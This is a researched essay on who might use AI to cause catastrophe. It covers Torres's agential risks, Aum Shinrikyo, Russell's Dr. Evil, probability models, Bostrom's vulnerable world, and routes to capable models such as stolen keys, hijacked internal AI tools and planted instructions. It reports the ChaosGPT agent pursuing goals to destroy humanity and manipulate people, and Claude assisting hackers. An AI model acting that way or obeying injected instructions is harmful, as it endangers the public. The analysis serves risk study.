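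### Torres and the doomsday button

The philosopher Émile P. Torres gives the most developed account of these people. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) objected that scholars who study threats to humanity's survival had described the weapons in detail but said almost nothing about who would use them. A weapon does nothing until somebody uses it, so an estimate of the danger has to cover both the weapon and its user. Torres calls the combination an "agent-tool coupling", where "agent" means anyone who can choose their own actions, including an AI.

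Torres imagines two worlds. One has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but its people almost never resort to violence. The other has only one such technology, but its people love war. Someone who counts only the weapons will think the second world is safer, although its people are more likely to destroy themselves.

*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) also describes a version in which virtually everyone in the peaceful world has access to the weapons, but only a quarter of the people in the violent world do. This version is harder to accept, because the peaceful world is safe only if practically no one in it is violent. If one in a billion of its eight billion inhabitants were violent, eight people would have both the desire to use the weapons and access to them.

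Torres imagines a "doomsday button" that anyone could press to cause human extinction, and asks who would want to press it. Anyone who pressed it deliberately would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die. Most violent people don't meet both conditions. Thieves and dictators generally want to live. Suicide bombers are willing to die, but usually for the sake of a group they expect to survive them.

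Torres names several kinds of people who might meet both conditions. Some religious believers think that the world must end before a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists think the planet would be better off without us. In 2010, for example, a man named James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded programmes that would discourage people from having children. Others have a private grievance, like the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 and whose unexploded bombs might have killed hundreds more. Finally, there are negative utilitarians, who believe that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. As the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, that view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer. (Torres also counts a superintelligent AI as a potential destroyer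 in its own right, but that is not a case of misuse.)

Torres thinks that Lee and the Columbine students would probably have pressed the button, but nobody can check this. The students wanted revenge on their school, and Torres can only guess that they would have extended it to all of humanity. No notable group in history has wanted to kill both itself and everyone else. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who died in 1997 killed only themselves.

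The button also leaves out almost everything that stops people in practice. Pressing it takes a second and no skill, so it measures only whether someone wants to carry out an attack. A real attack takes months of work, during which the attacker may change their mind, fall out with their helpers or attract the police. The button is therefore a poor model of any weapon available today, but a better model of an AI system that could carry out a whole plan from a one-sentence instruction. The more of the work such a system does, the more it matters how many people want to carry out an attack.

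### Goals short of extinction

People who want a catastrophe don't all want the same one. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four goals, which are largely independent of motives:

- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilisation
- starting global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction.

Radical environmentalists with similar motives can have different goals. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes the Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto called humankind a "cancer" to be removed from the planet, and RISE, a group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened revolutionaries. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society but did not aim for human extinction.

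An attacker's goal rules out some weapons. RISE could not use anything that would make the Earth uninhabitable, because its members planned to live there. Torres suggests that a negative utilitarian would avoid any weapon that might leave survivors in misery.

A connected AI's usefulness also depends on the attacker's goal. The best evidence that AI agents help attackers concerns breaking into computers. That might appeal to someone who wants civilisation to stop working, although none of the known break-ins came close to causing that. Someone who wants extinction needs a different kind of weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider biological weapons the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly use to threaten humanity directly, and the evidence that AI helps beginners with these weapons is much weaker.

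It can be hard to tell which goal a real group has. In one of the 2016 articles, Torres lists the Islamic State among movements that have advocated something like killing everyone. In the other, Torres argues that using weapons of total destruction would interfere with the group's plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. The same organisation can preach the apocalypse and plan to govern territory, and outsiders have to guess which aim will prevail.

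### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of these ideas, because it had an apocalyptic aim, scientists among its members, and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the fullest study of the cult and draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row.

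Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult became violent. It grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he said that it was inevitable but that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. This last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. By then its leaders had killed a member who tried to leave, a lawyer, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

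Asahara wanted an apocalyptic war, the third aim on Torres's list. He expected his followers to survive it, so by his own doctrine he would not have pressed a button that killed everyone. His organisation had money and scientists, and it tried to start a catastrophe in which most people would die. That was terrible, but it does not prove that anyone wants to end the world, even though the group is the example people cite most often.

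Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism. The first material it produced had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but didn't fall ill. The cult released it around Tokyo anyway. Its chemical weapons did work, and in March 1995 it used the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

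A capable AI might have fixed some of these failures, including a shortage of knowledge. According to the study's conclusions, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the leaders did the key work largely by themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from other people's skills. The head of the biological programme had studied viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria. A model could have provided some of the missing expertise without anyone else learning the secret. The cult could also have used it to recognise from the tests on mice that the material was harmless, and to look for the reason. It could also have avoided wasting effort on ideas such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.

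Other failures would have been harder for an AI to fix. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". The cult also avoided buying organisms from legitimate collections, probably because it feared the police could trace the purchase. Even with a dangerous organism, the cult would still have had to spread the material effectively, which it did badly.

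The police were another obstacle, although they did little to pursue the cult. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The arrests led the cult to expect a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities. An AI adviser could not have hidden those facilities from the police. If the cult had used a company's model, the company might also have noticed the plan, although a private copy would have avoided that.

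An adviser helps a group only if its leader listens. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum Shinrikyo's hierarchy gave power and resources to people with poor judgement about weapons. After the cult's biological attacks failed, its leader, Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek describes the cult's failure as overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. Suppose, for illustration, that it faced five independent obstacles and had a 20% chance of getting past each. Its chance of getting past all five would be about one in 3,000. If an AI raised the chance at two of the obstacles to 80%, the overall chance would rise to about one in 200. The AI would have made success 16 times as likely, but the cult would still almost certainly have failed.

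Aum kept trying after accidents and failures, and when biological weapons didn't work, it put its effort into chemical ones. Danzig and colleagues therefore treat a terrorist group's failures more as a warning than as a reassurance. A patient adviser that learns what went wrong would be particularly valuable to a group like this.

### Whether political aims hold people back

Many terrorism researchers see terrorists as political actors who behave rationally by their own standards, and Torres largely agrees. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted Northern Ireland, and couldn't have had it if society had collapsed or humanity had died out. A group with supporters, territory or a prospect of governing has something to lose. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or a global collapse is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term,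 mainly because the few who wanted it have lacked the means.

This argument is much stronger for extinction than for lesser catastrophes. A group can kill thousands of people and still have supporters and a country it hopes to rule. Groups can also abandon political restraint. Aum stood for parliament in 1990 and was trying to poison people in Tokyo within months of losing.

People who worry about extreme attackers reply that the exceptions matter most, because with a powerful enough weapon a single exception could do more harm than all the restrained groups together. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that there are exceptions, and argue that in a world of eight billion, a few people will almost inevitably come to see human extinction as the solution to their own troubles. They had found no violent group that explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. However, the 2025 attack on a fertility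 clinic in Palm Springs, California, which used a conventional bomb, was motivated by a related ideology that holds it is wrong to bring people into the world.

Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that an individual has much less chance than a group of causing such a catastrophe. They argue that in most cases a group's members would all need to share the aim, and that very few ideologies could unite people behind killing everyone. But the history of weapons programmes suggests that this protection is weaker than they think. Roughly a dozen of Aum's leaders carried out its attacks, while ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. Most of Biopreparat's scientists didn't know the purpose of their work either. A small core that shared the aim could direct a much larger workforce that didn't, and AI agents could do some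 of that workforce's job.

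## The film villain, and whether one such person is enough

The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo needed years of work, a large amount of money and many followers to get as far as they did. A film villain usually has all of these when the story opens and lacks only the weapon. People who worry about powerful AI often use this villain as a quick way to argue that somebody would use such a system to attack the world, and that one person is enough. Somebody probably would, but whether one person is enough depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

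### The Dr. Evil problem

The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who mostly works on a different danger, AI systems escaping human control. Developers usually give a machine a fixed objective. Russell thinks this is a mistake because the machine will pursue that objective even where it leaves out something people care about. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed building machines that try to satisfy human preferences without knowing in advance what those preferences are.

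Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes how Russell explained the method at Oxford in February 2025. A person and a machine play an "assistance game", in which both receive the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and to get permission before doing anything the person might dislike. It also has a reason to let the person switch it off, since a person who tries to do so probably has information the machine lacks.

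Even if this method worked perfectly, it would protect us only from machines that people chose to build with it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) was fairly hopeful that companies would adopt good standards, because failures would hurt their whole industry. He was less hopeful about enforcement. He wrote that the next Dr. Evil, wanting to take over the world, might "remove the safety catch" and use a badly designed system that destroys the world instead. He compared this to malware, which people still write although the software industry has strong reasons to want it gone. On the summary slide of a 2020 lecture, he described the problems of misuse and overuse as "completely unsolved".

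A well-designed machine could refuse to help Dr. Evil. In an article for Scientific American, Russell wrote that some people are "just plain evil" and that machines should neither help them nor learn from their example, though he also lists the preferences of evil people among the open problems of his method. But if one machine refused to help Dr. Evil, he would have a reason to look for another, so improving the safe design doesn't solve the problem.

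Russell's villain wants to rule the world, so if he destroyed it, that would be an accident that began as misuse. A villain could also do great harm with a system that obeyed him perfectly, as Claude largely obeyed the spies and hackers in Anthropic's reports. The two dangers require different work on the AI itself, but keeping dangerous systems away from the villain would help with both.

In the lecture slides *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) proposes that software should carry a proof that it is safe, and that hardware should refuse to run software without one. This would stop a villain who had to use the same chips as everybody else. But a great many existing chips make no such check, and a large state might make its own. The proposal also needs a definition of "safe" precise enough for a mathematical proof, and nobody has one for the large models in use today.

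### What the villain has to have

Dr. Evil represents the claim that at least one person would prefer an unsafe AI system to a safe one. A single real example refutes the argument that safe AI will be enough because everybody will want it. GTG-10007, ShinyHunters and the other groups in Anthropic's reports are such examples, since they all wanted a system that would help them do harm.

An existence claim doesn't tell us how many such people there are or how likely they are to succeed. A film avoids these questions by giving its villain everything the plot requires:

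- aims so extreme that no amount of death or damage puts him off
- the competence to make a complicated plan work
- enough money to pay for it
- loyal helpers who don't ask questions, resign or call the police.

People rarely have all four. Even Dr. Evil, the parody of a James Bond villain in the *Austin Powers* comedies, mostly wants a ransom, so he needs people alive to pay it. Someone with a fortune and a devoted staff usually has a lot to lose. Aum came unusually close to having all four, and its biological weapons still failed.

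A connected AI could increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe by providing some of what they lack. Suppose, for illustration, that among people who want a catastrophe, one in ten has the skill, one in ten has the money and one in ten has the helpers, and that these are unrelated. Only one in 1,000 has all three. If an AI can replace the skill and the helpers, people need only the money, which one in ten has. That makes a hundred times as many people capable of causing a catastrophe, even though no more people want one. The real increase would be much smaller wherever the plan needs physical labor, equipment or materials, as weapons do.

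*Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Torres, Nautilus, 2019) discusses how fewer killers are needed to cause a given number of deaths. Torres quotes an example from Russell, in which three people write a program and release millions of small armed drones on a city. Unlike a million guns, which are of little use without a million soldiers, the drones would not need soldiers. The example illustrates well how software can replace loyal helpers, but it doesn't explain how three people could buy, arm and load millions of drones without anyone noticing. The freelancers in Russia who were working on a swarm in 2026 had got as far as putting software on some circuit boards.

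### ChaosGPT

In spring 2023, someone gave an AI agent the film villain's instruction. According to Know Your Meme, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted its first video on 5 April, showing an agent running on Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent framework built around OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user gave the agent a name, a character and a set of goals, then left it to act by itself. The goals were to destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, manipulate people and become immortal.

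The agent began by searching the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, an old Soviet nuclear bomb. Futurism quotes its plan, which was to analyse the search results, write an article about them and then design strategies for including such weapons in its long-term planning. It had no way to get a nuclear weapon, and the plan contained no step for getting one. IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* reports that it then tried and failed to recruit other GPT agents, and joined Twitter to gain influence over people. When Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* appeared, the agent's only effect on the outside world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

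The experiment did no harm because the system was weak. It was connected to the internet, and no safeguard stopped it from pursuing the goal. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* pointed out that the experiment was one of the first things anyone did with Auto-GPT. It argued that if somebody builds an AI capable of causing severe harm, only one person has to ask for that harm.

ChaosGPT is good evidence that somebody will tell an AI agent to kill everyone. It doesn't show much about whether that person will mean it, because this was most likely a joke or a stunt. The user filmed the agent and put the videos online, where the first one got more than 119,000 views. Somebody who sincerely wanted to kill everyone would have had little reason to publicize the attempt.

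Jokes matter to the argument, however. Torres's list of people who might press a doomsday button leaves out those who would press it for fun. More people would give an AI system a destructive instruction if it took only a few seconds to type and they expected nothing to happen. Most of the jokers would presumably stop once everyone knew that a system could really do it, but some might misjudge what their system could do. A company's current model would very probably refuse such a blunt request, but a copy without safeguards might not.

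### How small chances add up

The claim that one person is enough is really a claim about large numbers of people. Suppose that N people each make one attempt to cause mass harm, and that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case, at least one succeeds:

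P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so the chance of disaster depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of successes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system has 1.2 billion users and that one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, intends mass harm. If each of those people has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding, there will be 1.2 successes on average, and the chance of at least one is about 70%. A catastrophe is then more likely than not, even though almost every user is harmless and almost every attacker fails.

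The result changes a great deal with small changes in the inputs:

| People who try (N) | Chance that each succeeds (p) | Expected successes (pN) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 in 100 | 12 | Over 99.99% |
| 120 | 1 in 100 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 12 | 1 in 100 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 120 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 12 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.012 | 1.2% |

Cutting either rate tenfold reduces the chance of a disaster from 70% to 11%, and cutting both reduces it to about 1%. To keep the chance below 1% with 120 people trying, the protection would have to be good enough that each attempt has less than about one chance in 12,000 of causing a disaster.

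The example also leaves out time. If 11% is the chance for one year, and nothing changes, the chance over ten years is back up to 70%.

### How long a civilisation would last

The physician John Sotos built a model around this point about time in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He observes that very few people have ever been able to end our civilisation, but biotechnology might give this power to thousands or millions. He asked how long a civilisation could survive that, on Earth or any other planet, since short lifetimes might explain why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations.

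His model has two parameters. E is the number of people or groups with the means to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving one year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance of surviving y years is that number raised to the power y. Half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 0.7/(E × P) years.

If 1,000 people had the means to end a civilisation and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the civilisation's median lifetime would be about 700 years. With 100,000 such people, it would be seven years. Sotos estimated how many people might have the skill from publications in PubMed, a database of medical research, and arrived at a median lifetime for our civilisation of decades to centuries.

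This prediction follows from very strong assumptions. Sotos assumes that the people act independently and that the weapon never fails. He treats everyone in E as having something like Torres's doomsday button, which Aum never came close to having. Someone who can publish a biology paper is also a long way from being able to end civilisation.

The assumption that E and P never change may matter even more. In the example with 1,000 people, if that number grows by 10% a year as the technology spreads, the median lifetime falls from 700 years to about 45. If the annual risk instead shrinks by 1% a year because defences slowly improve, the total chance of disaster over all future time is only about 10%. Whether ruin or survival is more likely therefore depends on a trend that the model leaves out. The model does show that a small constant risk isn't acceptable indefinitely, because over enough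 years disaster becomes nearly certain.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general version of the argument, without predicting a date. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, so only nine states have them. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed, by attackers who included nihilists, extortionists and people who simply wanted to see what happened.

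He thinks we were lucky with nuclear physics and may not be lucky with every later invention. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

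Bostrom says one necessary ingredient is the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. His argument that they exist is essentially the counting argument. People are so varied that, for any action, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction will choose it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred from mass destruction, which today would mean over 8,000 people. He gives no data for this figure, which is ten times the rate in the invented example above.

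For Bostrom, whether one attacker is enough depends on how much harm the technology lets them do. Someone with a homemade nuclear bomb can destroy a city but not civilisation, so devastation would take hundreds of attackers. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. But if five such people could make a disease that kills billions, one success would be sufficient, and he expects civilisation would last only a few years. A technology is therefore dangerous enough to devastate the world if it makes moderate harm extremely easy, or extreme harm moderately easy. AI agents have moved computer intrusion some way towards the first condition by making it easier, but the individual break-ins so far have been small. There is no public evidence that AI agents have made extreme harm moderately easy.

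He also suggests that halving the number of people who want destruction might reduce the risk from this sort of technology by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. It might be one or thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. There are nearly four such ranges between one person and 8,000, and going from 8,000 to 4,000 removes only three-tenths of one, or about 8% of the risk.

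The invented example gives a different answer. Halving the number of people who try from 120 to 60 lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to 45%, and repeated halving soon makes it very small. The answers differ because Bostrom is considering a technology that almost any willing person could use successfully, while in the example 99 out of 100 attackers fail. Reducing the number of attackers is well worth doing when attacks are that hard, but if anyone can succeed, there will usually be enough attackers left to cause a disaster. How much AI helps a beginner therefore also affects which kind of prevention makes sense.

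Bostrom's solution for the easy case is extremely effective policing. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that it would cost 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages, on the grounds that people already know them. One disadvantage, which Torres points out, is that corrupt officials could misuse such a system for totalitarian ends. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is also wary of relying too much on governance, and doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way.

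### Attackers are not lottery tickets

In the formula, every attacker has the same small chance of success, and no attacker affects another's chance. Real attackers differ from this in several ways, most of which make a disaster less likely than the formula implies.

The people who most want mass destruction may be the least able to cause it. Becoming a good biologist takes years of patient study and cooperation, and a person who can manage that usually has a career, friends and reasons to want the world to continue. Someone consumed by rage often struggles to finish anything. If intent and competence are negatively related, we can't estimate p from what an ordinary user could do with the system. In the invented example, if people with murderous aims were ten times less likely to succeed than other people, p would fall from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the chance of a disaster would be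 11%.

But there are exceptions. Ted Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor. American investigators concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. Exceptions like these have a large influence on the total risk, so an average describes the group poorly. Suppose that 119 of the 120 attackers each have one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, and the last has an even chance. The probability of at least one success is then about 56%, and nearly all of it comes from that one person.

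The main reply to this objection is that AI may supply the missing competence. If we have been safe because the people who want a catastrophe can't produce one, a system that makes its skill available to anyone removes that protection. This is the best argument for taking the villain seriously, but so far the evidence for it is much stronger for computer intrusion than for biological weapons. Bad judgement like that of Aum's leader would also still hinder an attacker, though less if the AI did the work itself than if it only gave advice.

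Attempts are not independent either, particularly when everyone uses the same AI system. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system's safeguards work and nobody succeeds, and a 50% chance that they have a flaw that gives each attacker a 2% chance of success. On average, each attacker still has a 1% chance. But the probability of at least one success falls from 70% to about 46%, because half the time every attacker fails. The other half of the time, we should expect two or three disasters instead of one. Shared safeguards therefore make a disaster less likely but a series of disasters more likely. Attackers also imitate one another. Bostrom expects that after a first nuclear attack by a private person, many more people would think of trying one.

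Detection stops some attempts before they get far. If police, suppliers and AI companies stopped nine in ten of the 120 attackers early, the chance would again fall from 70% to 11%. That assumes they catch skilled and unskilled attackers equally often, which is unlikely. People who announce their aims to a chatbot are easy to catch and would probably have failed anyway, so the ones who remain are more dangerous than average. Fear of punishment is also a weaker deterrent than usual, since some of these people are willing to die.

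The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows how many users intend mass harm or how many of those would succeed. Suppose we are sure only that between one in a billion and one in a million of the 1.2 billion users intend it, and that between one in 10,000 and one in ten of them would succeed. The expected number of successes is then between 0.00012 and 120, so the chance of a disaster could be anywhere from about 1 in 8,000 to practically certain. Someone who already believes that a disaster is very unlikely, or that it is almost sure to happen, can find numbers in these ranges to support that belief.

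History narrows the range slightly. No private group has ever killed a million people. If the yearly chance of such an attack had been 6%, we would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 50 years without one, so the yearly chance was probably lower. But a yearly chance of one in 50 would fit the record quite well, and so would one in 5,000. The record also comes almost entirely from a time when attackers had no AI agents. The counting argument is valid and shows why being safe from almost everyone isn't enough, but we can't use it to determine whether the risk is 1% or 70%.

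### Movie-plot threats

The security expert Bruce Schneier has long criticised governments for defending against "movie-plot threats", which are vivid and very specific scenarios. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, a 2005 essay for Wired, he argued that defending against one scenario is useful only if the defender has guessed right. If a city searches bags at underground stations, a bomber can go to a cinema instead. Schneier wanted governments to spend the money on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help regardless of what the attackers plan.

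The objection applies well to Dr. Evil as a character. Every detail we add to him makes him easier to imagine but less likely to exist. A company that had him in mind might train its model to refuse to destroy humanity and think it had dealt with the problem. The people in Anthropic's biology cases asked for help with grant applications, and a sensible attacker would do the same.

Schneier objects to guessing how an attack will happen. His criticism applies less well to the counting argument, which doesn't depend on any such guess. The argument also supports the kind of measures he prefers. Checks on everyone who orders DNA, for instance, work equally well against a cult, a lone scientist and an attacker nobody thought of. His criticism is a good reason to ignore the details of the villain, but not a reason to think that extreme attackers are too rare to matter.

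### Two presidents and two films

Films have at least twice helped interest an American president in the dangers of computers. The better-documented case is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager with a home computer dials into a military system and almost starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Ronald Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* dates the meeting to 8 June 1983, but takes its account from Kaplan's book, so it isn't independent confirmation.

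Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months after asking his question, Reagan signed a classified directive on the security of government computers, NSDD-145. Willis Ware, a computer scientist whom the film's writers had consulted, had been warning about the weakness since 1967, but the film brought the warning to a president who could order people to act on it. The directive also gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers, which was unpopular, and Congress passed a law in 1987 to limit that role.

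The second case is weaker. In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's enemy is an AI that has escaped human control and that several governments are competing to capture and use as a weapon. At the end of October, Biden signed an executive order on AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. This is one aide's remark, and it suggests that the film added to a concern Biden already had. His staff had been working on AI for months, and AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July. The order also had little to do with the plot. Among other things, it required companies to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models and called for screening of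 synthetic DNA. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In both cases the film was useful because experts worked out what to do about it. On their own, films are a very poor guide to which dangers deserve attention, because filmmakers choose dangers that look good on a screen. A consultant in Mali writing surveillance software makes a dull villain, and so does an agent trying to break into its 900th online shop. Fiction also tends to put the danger in one person's character, as the name "Dr. Evil" does. *WarGames* is an exception because it has no villain. The boy thinks he is playing a game, and he can do so much damage only because somebody has connected a computer that controls missiles to a telephone line. To answer Reagan's question, Vessey only had to find out whether such teenagers could get in, not how many of them there were.

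## Who can get access to the most capable systems

Anyone with an email address and a way to pay can buy access to most AI systems. But since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have limited the most dangerous abilities of their best models to users they have vetted, a policy known as restricted access. How much this protects people depends on what else a malicious person can use instead and how well the companies enforce the restrictions.

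### Four ways to a capable model

An attacker can open an ordinary account, steal someone else's, download an open-weight model and run it privately, or take over an AI system that another organisation has connected to its own computers. The developer's position is different in each case:

| Route | What the developer can see | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | The requests and replies, and whatever the user gave as a name and payment details | Single requests, with refusals and filters, and the whole account, with a ban |
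| A stolen account or key | The same requests, under an innocent customer's name | The same, but a ban also cuts off the customer |
| An open-weight model run privately | Nothing | Nothing, once the files are public |
| Another organisation's connected AI | Requests that seem to come from that organisation | Some attempts to hijack the model, but not what the organisation allows it to do |

A developer can learn the most about users with ordinary accounts. When Anthropic suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, it can demand proof of identity and ban anyone who doesn't provide it. Some business customers have an agreement that Anthropic will keep no record of their conversations, and researchers doing sensitive biology for state institutions have abused such agreements to avoid notice. Anthropic therefore keeps data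 from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

Bans work less well against someone with a large supply of accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts in 2026 to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to another pool. Most criminals have fewer resources than Alibaba, but they can buy from the resellers Alibaba used.

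### The trade in stolen keys

Much of the access the resellers sell is stolen. Some criminals collect exposed API keys, as the French-speaking activist GTG-50029 did, and others take keys from companies they have broken into. They can sell the keys or use them for their own attacks. People linked to ShinyHunters used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), an account of Google's November findings, describes thieves breaking into cloud accounts and running up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a day. In the worst cases, the charges reached $1 million before anyone intervened. Underground shops resell this access for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text companies count to measure a model's use.

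Some resellers of AI access cheat their customers. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

Thieves who run up a huge bill on a stolen API key tend not to keep their access for long, because the bill eventually gets the owner's attention. Those who use a key sparingly are harder to notice. Either way, a thief gets only the access that the victim had. An ordinary customer's key gives access to the models that anyone can buy, with the same refusals and filters. A key stolen from a vetted organisation could be far more useful, so restricting access makes a small number of keys especially worth stealing.

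### Running a model in private

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines doesn't need an API key. They can leave out the filters and retrain the model to refuse less. No company can cut them off, which is how Mali's surveillance platform Lakana 360 survived Anthropic's ban on its programmer. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it.

Many attackers still use models hosted on a company's servers. For example, a note in the settings of exploit_agent, the framework that turns software updates into attacks, described a key for accessing a hosted model. Attackers would have little reason to risk detection by using hosted models if these were no better or more convenient than private ones. As long as attackers use hosted models, developers can see at least part of what they are doing.

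### The Binance theft

The remaining route, using an organisation's own AI to attack it, got wide attention after hackers stole more than $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October 2026. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) describes it as the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. The previous largest was $1.5 billion.

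Binance published an initial report five days later. According to The Block's summary, *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the campaign began in June, when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they used a fake job offer to get another employee to download a coding assignment containing malware. On 20 October they used that employee's work computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. Nine days later, they used what they had found there to empty the wallets.

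The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking unit, and North Korea denied it. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

It is not clear how much the AI contributed. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) also reports that the attackers used the tool to get from one engineer's computer to the others. But none of these accounts explains what the tool was for, which model it used, or whether the model made any decisions. The attackers may have given instructions to an agent that had access to many machines, or they may have exploited an ordinary flaw in the software around it. The tool was one of several techniques Binance lists, and most of the others were familiar kinds of deception and malware. The report is also an early account by the victim, which has a reason to emphasize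 how sophisticated the attackers were.

Even so, the theft suggests that an internal AI tool can help an intruder with lateral movement, which few of the banned hackers in Guru and colleagues' study used AI for. If the tool ran on an outside company's model, that company would have seen requests from a legitimate customer, perhaps resembling routine maintenance. Binance was in a much better position to prevent this because it could limit what the tool could reach. It has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls.

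Google found that a suspected North Korean group had broken into companies and altered the settings of a coding assistant there, so that opening the assistant installed malware. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then exposed its keys for several developers' models to the group. The group used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. An attacker who hijacks one company's AI can therefore steal keys to use against the next company.

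### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and had developed ways to exploit many of them, also without guidance.

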